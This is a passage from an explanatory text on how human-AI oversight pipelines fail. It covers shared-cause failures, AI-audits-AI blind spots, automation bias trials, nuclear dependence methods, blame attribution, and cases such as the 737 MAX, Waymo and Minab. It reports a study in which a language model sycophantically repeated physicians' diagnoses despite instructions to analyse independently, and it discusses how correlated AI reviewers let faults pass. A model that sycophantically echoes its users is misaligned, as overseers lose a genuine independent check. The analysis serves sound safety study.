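P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term is the probability of the shared cause, and the second is the probability that both components fail separately. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability of joint failure is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.108%. It would be 0.01% if the components failed independently. Although only one in ten of each component's failures has a shared cause, shared causes make joint failures about 11 times as frequent and account for more than 90% of them.

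Improving each component may therefore achieve very little. If engineers cut the separate failures tenfold but leave the shared cause alone, the probability that both components fail falls only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Adding a third component exposed to the same cause has about the same effect. Removing half of the shared causes would reduce the probability to about 0.06%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems. An auditor built on the same model as the system it checks may have the same blind spots, and adding more auditors of the same kind cannot bring the miss rate below the share of faults that fall in those blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a β of 0.9 for an auditor from the same model family. If each system missed 1% of faults, both would then miss about 0.9%, and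 the audit would catch only about a tenth of the faults the first system missed. The β of 0.9 was not measured, so the example does not show how large the problem is in practice.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also warn that the model treats two reviewers with nothing in common as independent. Such reviewers may still miss the same hard cases, so an organisation that has removed every shared component still needs to measure how much their misses overlap.

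An analyst who does not look far enough upstream can easily overlook a shared cause. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of two reviewers who get their information from services that appear separate but read the same database. In another example, an action needs approval from three of five AI reviewers, and three of the five rely on the same out-of-date data. One fault is then enough to get a harmful action approved. The paper proves that adding reviewers while still requiring only three approvals cannot increase the number of faults needed for this to happen. Using three different models does not protect against this fault if all three use the same data. Three copies of one model with separate sources would be better protected against bad data, though not against a flaw in the model.

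At the clinic, a wrongly loaded scan is a shared cause of this kind because it misleads both the AI and the radiologist. Neither a more accurate model nor a second radiologist looking at the same screen would prevent this.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

A shared cause can also make a person's task harder without making it impossible, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, was conventional automation, not AI. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, but it relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors.

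In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri analyse the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor failed and read 74.5 degrees, while the right one never went above 15.3. MCAS used the left sensor and later began to push the nose down.

The same false reading also set off the captain's stick shaker, a noisy warning that the aircraft may be about to stall, which continued until the end of the flight. It turned on two warning lights and corrupted the captain's display, so the two pilots' instruments showed different readings. A message that the sensors disagreed did not appear because it depended on an option the airline had not bought.

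The crew worked out part of the answer. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, they cut the electric power to the part of the tail that it was moving, so its third activation had no effect. But they had left the automatic throttle on, and the aircraft was now flying so fast that they could not turn the manual control wheel against the pressure of the air. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft went into a dive from which they could not recover. Their training had not covered MCAS, and Jafarli and Al-Douri suggest that the noise may have contributed to the pilots' poor communication.

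Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the simulator tests behind this assumption had not included the other alarms that a false sensor reading would set off. An event tree for the accident therefore needs the probability that the crew fails *given a faulty sensor and all its alarms*, which is likely to be higher than the probability that a crew fails when the only problem is an unexpected nose-down movement.

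Jafarli and Al-Douri roughly estimate that high stress and reduced attention almost triple the probability that the crew makes an error in holding the control column, from 0.00029 to 0.0008. These figures come from general multipliers for human error, not from measurements of 737 crews.

The covariance formula also applies to this accident if one sorts flights by whether the sensor works instead of by difficulty. Both the software and the crew are more likely to fail on flights with a faulty sensor. But the remedies differ. When two reviewers find the same cases hard, an organisation can look for a reviewer with different weaknesses or send those cases to a specialist. On Flight 302, a better pilot would still have faced the false alarms, but software that compared the two sensors could have detected the disagreement and not pushed the nose down.

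## How AI advice changes the reviewer's judgement

An AI system can also cause a reviewer to fail by changing her judgement. Suppose the clinic's radiologist would have noticed a faint tumour if she had read the scan alone, but she passes over it after seeing the AI's result of "clear". She missed the tumour because the AI had missed it, not because the scan was too hard for her or because a shared fault misled her.

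As with the mammograms and bowel lesions, one can measure this influence by taking the cases the AI gets wrong and comparing how often people err on them with and without its advice.

### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the system missed

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on its absence, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to an *error of commission*, in which a person acts on wrong advice, or an *error of omission*, in which she fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The radiologist makes an error of commission if she calls back a healthy patient because the output was "suspicious", and an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour because the output was "clear". Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes simulator studies in which pilots shut down an engine after a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand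 that they would not.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that errors often blamed on complacency can have other causes, which can affect even people who distrust the system. A mammogram reader who has to explain away many false marks may have too little time left to search the rest of the image, and telling her to trust the tool less would not give her more time. She may also start to require stronger evidence in unmarked areas, and stop recalling patients for moderately suspicious features that she would once have followed up.

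### When relying on the system is reasonable

When an AI system doesn't flag a problem, that can be good evidence that there isn't one. Of every 1,000 scans at the clinic, 100 show a tumour. The AI marks 90 of these "suspicious", along with 90 healthy scans. It marks the other 820 scans "clear", and 10 of them show a tumour. A "clear" result therefore lowers the probability of a tumour from 10% to 1.2%, and a radiologist who ignored it would lose useful information.

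A radiologist's reliance on an AI's output becomes a bias when she gives the output more weight than its track record justifies, or when she skips evidence that she had the time and the duty to examine. One missed tumour is not enough to tell whether she did either, because even a radiologist who weighs the output perfectly will sometimes be wrong.

The radiologist may reasonably treat the AI's "clear" as evidence, and doing so may make her own judgement more accurate. But the clinic then no longer has her judgement as a separate check on the AI.

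### Why a better model can weaken the check

Suppose a new version of the clinic's model misses 1 tumour per 1,000 scans instead of 10 and raises as many false alarms as before. If the radiologist still catches 40% of the misses, she now finds one tumour in about every 2,000 "clear" scans she reads carefully, compared with one in every 205 before. Reading each scan carefully takes the same effort, so she has less reason to do it. She also sees fewer of the model's errors and has less chance to learn what they look like.

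Stein calls the result *learned carelessness*, and warns that a review aid that is right 95% of the time may do the most harm after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Such a reviewer checks less, unlike the pharmacist, whose acceptance rate rose only because the new model had removed errors that she would have caught.

The pipeline may still improve even if the pharmacist accepts a larger share of the model's errors. She accepted 1,200 of the old model's 4,000 capability errors. If a new model made 1,000 such errors and she accepted all of them, 200 fewer wrong doses would reach patients. If it made 2,000 and she accepted 80%, 400 more wrong doses would reach patients. The pipeline improves only if the number of errors falls by a larger factor than her acceptance rate rises.

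An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how strongly people can follow a system that has started well. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. All the radiologists saw the 10 right suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from that start.

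Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong AI can suppress people's corrections, which they call the "dominance trap". Their counts from seven clinical datasets give little support for this. Clinicians who were right at first switched to a wrong answer in 9% to 36% of cases where the AI was wrong. The two highest rates, 22% and 36%, came from studies in which the AI was less accurate than the clinicians. In the four studies where the final decisions were less accurate than the AI alone, clinicians kept wrong answers despite right advice more often than they kept right answers despite wrong advice. However, these studies covered different tasks, so they do not test what happens when one model improves.

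### Wrong advice given to trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects people from wrong advice. Their 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A random half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the others received error-free ones. About 70% of the participants chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

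Assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

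These averages include the three cases on which both groups received good advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, at 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis.

The trial had no group without AI advice, so some of the gap may be help that the flawed-advice group missed rather than harm from the errors. Stein cites an earlier study of clinicians in 13 US states that did measure unaided accuracy. An ordinary AI model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. Harm from bad advice therefore made up 72% to 80% of the gap between the two. Adding explanations to the biased model's output made no significant difference, and accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level.

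### An aid that helped some readers and hindered others

The trial in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without a detection tool had found no significant average effect. Povyakalo and colleagues looked for opposite effects that cancelled each other out. They measured the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without the tool. They measured each reader's skill, also without the tool, as

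skill = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy patients recalled.

A reader who recalled patients at random would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted two equations for the probability that a reader of a given skill recalls a cancer of a given difficulty, one with the tool and one without. The tool's estimated effect is the probability with the tool minus the probability without it, and they used this effect to divide readers and cancers into groups.

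The 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers with the tool than without it (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers when they used it (3.4 to 25.7). That loss was larger than their original lead over the other readers, since without the tool they had recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the others 29%.

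The tool correctly marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, and the missing marks may have reassured the skilled readers. But the effect was not significant among just the cancers the tool missed, so this explanation is unproven. The result is also based on about 90 decisions, of which roughly 13 changed for the worse. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the boundaries between groups after seeing where the effects were, which makes a significant result easier to find.

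In Dratsch's experiment, by contrast, experience gave some protection. But years of experience are not the same as measured skill, and Dratsch's radiologists saw a wrong rating, while the mammogram readers had to notice a cancer that the tool had left unmarked.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied such omissions in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They used 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed. Twenty readers judged the cases with the tool and 19 others without it.

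| What the tool did | Cancers | Recalled with the tool | Recalled without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The gap was widest where the tool had marked nothing. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images, but the gap remained when they were excluded. Readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so differences between the readers may explain part of it. Readers with the tool recalled fewer patients of every kind, including patients whose cancers the tool had marked correctly.

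The readers with the tool had all used it in the earlier trial, where it marked about 70% of the cancers. Nobody told them that it would now mark only a third. Of the ten who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought the tool had missed the same proportion as before. Reviewers may therefore be slow to notice when a system they know becomes less reliable.

### Who should answer first

A hospital might try to protect its physicians' judgement by having them answer before they see the AI's advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared this order with the reverse in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response and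 could then revise their answers.

The physicians who answered first scored 75% on average before using the AI and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The difference of about 3 points between the groups' final scores was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

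When physicians answered first, their answers influenced the model, so the two judgements were not separate. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases in which the model had been given a physician's three initial diagnoses with 29 in which it had not, matched by case description. The model's analysis was meant to be independent, but it included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the first group and 3% of the second. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

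The model had been instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer. The study's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, links the result to *sycophancy*, a tendency of language models to agree with their users. One suspected cause is training that rewards answers people like. A physician who treats the model's agreement as a second opinion may therefore be relying on a repetition of her own. Running the model on the case alone and saving its analysis before the physician's answer enters the system would be safer, because the analysis would then be independent even if the model didn't follow its instructions.

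The comparison of 58 cases was not planned in advance, and a larger study might find a different gap. The trial also cannot show which order better protects against wrong advice. The model alone averaged 87%, well above the unaided physicians, so following it usually helped. Among the physicians who answered first, consulting the AI improved the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

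Alberdi and colleagues warned in 2009 that recording a provisional decision may not help. The extra step takes time, which could make a rushed search worse. The step also won't help if the reader has become stricter about which cases she will recall without a prompt.

### Warnings, accountability and training

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning that varies from case to case. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the trial's design matched the earlier one, but here both groups received the flawed advice. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average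 of ratings from three language models of different families.

The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the result does not show which helped. Other models may also detect deliberate errors more easily than a model's natural ones. If all three rating models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light would be green, and physicians might be even more likely to accept the mistake.

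Stein reviews evidence for other remedies. People who felt personally accountable for their decisions made fewer errors of commission and omission, while just following procedures did not protect against errors as well. Training works better when it exposes people to actual system failures than when it only warns that failures are possible. Adding reviewers is less promising, because teams did no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had not flagged.

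Working with AI can also make people's errors more or less alike. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 576 medical novices who learned to find lung cancer on CT scans. AI help during training made them more accurate, even when they later worked without it, but it led to more shared errors than help during the diagnostic task itself. A hospital that asks two doctors trained this way for separate opinions may therefore get less protection against mistakes than their individual accuracy suggests. The timing of the help seems to matter, because in a second experiment, AI help during earlier diagnostic work reduced the errors novices shared when they later worked alone.

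### How nuclear analysts adjust for dependence

Nuclear analysts have long had to deal with one human error making the next more likely. An operator who misreads a situation may fail at the following task for the same reason. THERP, a method that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published for the NRC in 1983, has five levels of dependence. If P is the basic human error probability (HEP) for the later task, these formulas give the probability of failing it after failing the earlier one:

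| Dependence | Formula | Result if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19P) / 20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) / 7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + P) / 2 | 0.51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

Each formula is a version of

d + (1 − d)P,

where d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. In a fraction d of cases, the earlier error makes the later one certain. In the rest, the operator fails at the usual rate. If both tasks have a basic HEP of 0.01, the probability of failing both is one in 10,000 with zero dependence and about one in 200 with high dependence. The analyst's choice of level can therefore matter far more than the basic HEP.

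In the NRC's newer method, set out in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), analysts assess how the earlier failure changed the conditions for the later task. The earlier failure may alter the situation, use up staff or equipment that the later task needs, or leave people with a mistaken picture of what is happening.

The analyst first checks whether the two tasks share a function or system, people, a location or a procedure, and whether they are close in time. If they share none of these, the failures are independent. If both rely on the same faulty procedure and nobody can correct it in between, the later failure is certain. In other cases, the analyst can make a quick estimate or recalculate the human error probability (HEP) in detail under the changed conditions.

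*Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022) gives values for the quick estimate. If the earlier failure makes the situation unfamiliar or biases people's understanding of it, the added probability of failure is 0.05. If it does both, the value is 0.1. If it leaves them with a wrong understanding because the two tasks require closely linked thinking, the value is 0.3. These values replace d in the formula above, so a basic HEP of 0.01 becomes about 0.06, 0.11 or 0.31. The analyst can omit the adjustment if there is good reason to expect people to recover, such as a new crew or a different source of information.

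### From two people to a person and an AI system

The same formula can describe the influence of wrong AI advice. Let P be the error rate of people without advice on the cases that the AI gets wrong. Then d is the share of their right decisions that the wrong advice turns into errors, after subtracting any errors that it happens to prevent:

d = (error rate with advice − P) / (1 − P).

| Cases the AI got wrong | Wrong without advice | Wrong with advice | d |
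|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers in the 50-reader mammography trial | 57.1% | 59.4% | 0.05 |
| Bowel lesions | 47.9% | 58.2% | 0.20 |
| Cancers in the 2004 mammography experiment | 43% | 61% | 0.32 |

The values range from THERP's low level to about midway between moderate and high. The two mammography studies used the same tool, so an analyst cannot assign a product one level of dependence and apply it everywhere. The estimates are also rough, because the increase in the first row was not statistically significant and the last row compares different readers.

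IDHEAS-DEP covers only pairs of human failures, so an analyst applying it to the clinic would have to treat the AI's wrong output as the earlier failure. If a wrong "clear" only biases the radiologist's view of the scan, a basic human error probability (HEP) of 0.10 rises to about 0.15. If it gives her a wrong picture of the scan, the HEP rises to 0.37. The method has no rule for deciding which case applies to AI advice. Its allowance for a new crew could also mislead the analyst, because a second radiologist who sees the same "clear" has received the same wrong advice.

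Dependence between a person and an AI system may also change as the person learns how often the system is right. A value measured in a model's first month may be too low a year later, and a new version of the model may change the dependence again.

Kichline and colleagues adjust the probability of an error only after an earlier failure, because current practice does not lower that probability after an earlier success. With AI advice, adjusting only for failures would leave out most of the benefit, such as the errors the endoscopists avoided on bowel lesions the AI got right.

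An average basic HEP can be too low for the cases that the AI gets wrong, because those cases are often hard for people too. Endoscopists working alone were wrong on about 23% of all the bowel lesions. An analyst who combined that average with the correct d of 0.20 would predict that they accept or make an error on 38% of the cases the AI got wrong, but the actual figure was 58%.

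## Why shares of blame need not add up to 100%

In the hospital that uses a language model to recommend drug doses, 1,775 of every 100,000 recommendations end in a wrong dose. The hospital can use that rate to predict next year's errors and estimate how many a change would prevent. But if one wrong dose harms a patient and the family asks what caused it, someone has to find out what the model recommended, whether the machinery was working, and what the pharmacist saw and did.

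Capability limits started 1,200 of the 1,775 wrong doses, so before anyone investigates this case, there is a 68% chance that one started this error too. That does not make the capability limit 68% responsible. If the model's dose was wrong and the pharmacist accepted it, a correct dose from the model would have prevented the harm, and so would the pharmacist catching the error. By that test, each failure accounts for all of the harm.

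### Perfecting one component at a time

The same thing happens with rates. The 1,775 wrong doses consist of 1,200 capability errors and 100 fault errors that the pharmacist accepted, plus 475 right doses that she changed to wrong ones. Suppose the hospital could make one component perfect and leave the others as they are:

- **No capability limits.** The model gives the right dose in 4,000 more cases. The pharmacist spoils 0.5% of these, or 20, so the hospital prevents 1,200 − 20 = 1,180 wrong doses, or 66.5% of the total.
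- **No random faults.** By the same reasoning, the hospital prevents 100 − 5 = 95 wrong doses, or 5.4%.
- **No oversight failures.** The pharmacist catches every error and spoils nothing, so the hospital prevents all 1,775, or 100%. This assumes that she had a real opportunity to decide correctly every time.

The three shares add up to about 172% because 1,275 of the wrong doses count twice. The hospital could prevent each of these either by improving the model or its machinery, or by improving the review.

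Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, is a well-known example from medicine. Children who have it cannot properly break down a substance found in most protein, and if they eat an ordinary diet, that substance damages their brains. Either different genes or a special diet would prevent the damage, so one can attribute all of it to genes and also all of it to diet.

Shares can also add up to less than 100%. Suppose a doctor types in the wrong weight for a patient, and the model would have recommended the same wrong dose for the right weight. Correcting only the weight would not change the dose. Correcting only the model's response would produce a dose that suits the typed weight but not this patient. Each share is therefore zero, even though the patient gets the wrong dose.

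The total also depends on how large an improvement the hospital imagines. Since it can't eliminate every error, it might consider halving each component's error rates separately. This would prevent 33% of the wrong doses for capability limits, 3% for random faults and 50% for oversight, which add up to 86%.

### Fussell-Vesely importance and the Shapley value

Reliability engineers often use a component's *Fussell-Vesely importance*. This is the probability, given that the system has failed, that at least one minimal cut set containing the component's failure has occurred. In the hospital's case, it is 1,200 / 1,775 = 67.6% for capability limits, 100 / 1,775 = 5.6% for random faults and 100% for oversight.

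Many analysts calculate a component's share of blame with the one-at-a-time method, setting its failure probability to zero and seeing how far the risk falls. The two methods usually give nearly the same answer when failures are rare. They differ slightly here because the pharmacist would spoil 25 of the recommendations that the hospital had corrected.

If two insurers have to split a bill, they need shares that add up to 100%. Neither measure guarantees this, but the *Shapley value* does. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players gains by cooperating. Here, the players are the three components, and the gain is the number of wrong doses the hospital would prevent by perfecting them.

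Imagine that the hospital perfects the components one after another and credits each with the additional wrong doses it prevents. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all six possible orders:

| Order in which the hospital perfects them | Capability limits | Random faults | Oversight failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, faults, oversight | 1,180 | 95 | 500 |
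| Capability, oversight, faults | 1,180 | 0 | 595 |
| Faults, capability, oversight | 1,180 | 95 | 500 |
| Faults, oversight, capability | 0 | 95 | 1,680 |
| Oversight first (two orders) | 0 | 0 | 1,775 |
| Average of all six | 590 | 47.5 | 1,137.5 |

Dividing the averages by 1,775 gives about 33%, 3% and 64%. In effect, if a wrong dose needed two errors, each gets half.

| Measure | Capability | Faults | Oversight | Total | Question it answers |
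|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 66.5% | 5.4% | 100% | 172% | How many failures would disappear if only this component were perfect? |
| Fussell-Vesely | 67.6% | 5.6% | 100% | 173% | In how many failures was this component involved? |
| Shapley | 33% | 3% | 64% | 100% | How can we divide the failures so that the shares add up? |

A hospital deciding what to improve should use the one-at-a-time figures and the cost of each improvement. Fussell-Vesely importance is more useful for deciding which component's records to examine after a failure. The Shapley value suits the insurers, provided they agree on it beforehand.

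Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total, that two players who always contribute equally get equal shares, and that a player who never makes a difference gets nothing. These conditions are reasonable for dividing money, but no fact about the hospital makes an accepted wrong dose half the model's doing and half the pharmacist's. The rule splits the blame equally because the two errors were equally necessary, however careless or excusable each may have been.

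The split also depends on how one groups the components. Suppose a nurse also checks every dose, and a patient is harmed only because the model, the pharmacist and the nurse all err. The model's Shapley share is then one third. If the hospital counts the pharmacist and the nurse together as "human oversight", the model's share rises to one half, although the accident is the same.

### The car that asked about a school bus

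On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty driverless car run by Waymo approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus from behind.

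The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No" after a fourth vehicle had passed. The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

Here the person advised and the machine acted, the reverse of the usual roles. The worker's answer was wrong, so this looks like an oversight failure in which a person gives the system wrong information. Whether it was one depends on the opportunity condition. The NTSB's preliminary account has no details of what the worker could see, or for how long. If the video was blurred or the stop arms were out of view, the fault lies in the design of the remote service. If the connection delivered an old image, a random fault may have been involved, though there is no evidence of one.

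The car's part is also uncertain. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the signals were on. The car may have asked because it could not recognise the signals, which would be a capability limit in perception. Or it may have recognised them, asked for confirmation, and given one word from a remote worker more weight than its own camera data. That would also be a capability limit if the system was running as built.

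Had the worker answered "Yes", the car would presumably have waited. It would also have waited if it had recognised the stop arms and treated them as decisive. On 20 November 2025, the Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, but the company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). If Waymo had agreed, the car would not have been there. If each factor is judged separately by whether changing it would have prevented the incident, the worker, the car and the company's decision each get 100% of the blame. Under the Shapley value, the worker's share is half if an investigator considers only the worker and the car, and a third if the investigator also includes the company's decision.

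### What the earlier passings imply

Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin many times. The company described one cause in a filing to the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With this method, the software sometimes classified cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the cars drove on.

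Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. It finished installing a correction in all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November. But the Austin district had counted 20 citations by 1 December, so at least eight were not among the 12. Some of those may have had a different cause.

The filing attributes these incidents to the car's own reasoning, so a Waymo car could pass a stopped bus without a wrong answer from a remote worker. Replacing or retraining the worker in Michigan would therefore not have solved the wider problem. But the incidents do not show that the same defect was involved on 12 January. Waymo had installed the correction two months earlier, and this time the car stopped and sent a question to a remote worker, who gave a wrong answer.

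The earlier passings matter more for judging the company. By January, Waymo knew that its cars had trouble with school buses and that its correction had not ended the violations. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argues that Waymo kept treating stopped school buses as a situation its cars could handle while the cars were getting it wrong. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he adds that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars or routed the cars away from school buses, whose positions are available online.

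CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that they do perhaps ten times worse. Settling this dispute about rates would require counting how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter. Even a very low rate of improper passing would not explain why a particular car passed a stopped bus.

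The official findings are incomplete. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its account in March 2026, and CBS News reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months from January. NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after November 2025 (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

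### The strike on a school in Minab

The evidence is harder to assess in a military case. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children, though counts differ. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the compound by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and play markings in 2018.

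US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers plan strikes. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack on the school was a US war crime. Their report is not binding (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). The US has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

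Most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed people who described the Pentagon's inquiry to reporters. They allege that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI were to blame.

The official targeting database was outdated and still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting the entry.

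According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. The remark never reached commanders. If that is right, it is misleading to say the commanders ignored a warning, because they never received it.

**Over-reliance on AI.** Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that it is unclear why. Much of the work of preparing target lists, which used to take hours, took minutes with Maven.

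According to the Los Angeles Times, a Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for data quality or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final decision.

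Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do. That would be evidence against a random fault, but not against a capability limit. If Maven recommended the school because the database was wrong, and could not detect the error, then it had such a limit. Palantir would not necessarily be responsible for that limit, because it may have delivered exactly what the Pentagon ordered, while officers relied on a check that the software did not contain. After the strike, Palantir added functions that check for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter.

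If the allegations are true, correcting the database would almost certainly have taken the school off the target list, so the outdated entry gets close to 100% of the blame when causes are considered one at a time. Any percentages for the other causes would be guesses. A consistency check in Maven might have detected the playground, or it might have had only the old images to work with. More time might have led someone to look again, although earlier reviewers had looked at the building and changed nothing. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. It is unclear even from the officials' account whether such a review would have raised doubts.

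### Leveson's objection: accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, thinks dividing accidents among components is the wrong approach. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents in complex systems often come from interactions among parts that all work as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief signal, which was normal. The software registered the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and switched off the engines. An engineer who tested the legs and the software separately would have found no fault in either.

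Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst starts with a rule the system must obey, such as "never pass a school bus while its stop arm is out", and identifies everyone and everything that should enforce it. For Waymo, these include the car's software, the remote workers, the managers who decide where the cars may go, and the regulators. Each relies on assumptions about what the others are doing, and accidents happen when those assumptions are wrong. The analyst asks why each control was inadequate, and why people's decisions made sense to them at the time.

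Waymo's recall fits this description. Keeping out of a bus's way and improving a car's predictions are both sensible. The cars began to pass stopped buses only when the new predictions triggered the old feature. An investigator could assign half of the failure to each, but those shares would not help find the problem, which was that nothing gave staying still for a stop arm priority over getting out of the way. The correction added that priority. If the accounts of Minab are right, officers similarly thought that the software would catch outdated intelligence, while its maker thought that was the customer's job.

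Leveson also objects that a chain of events has no natural starting point. An investigator of the Austin incident could start with the worker's "No", the car's question, the August software release or the refusal to suspend service. The choice of starting point determines which components can share the blame.

### Elish's objection: blame falls on the nearest human

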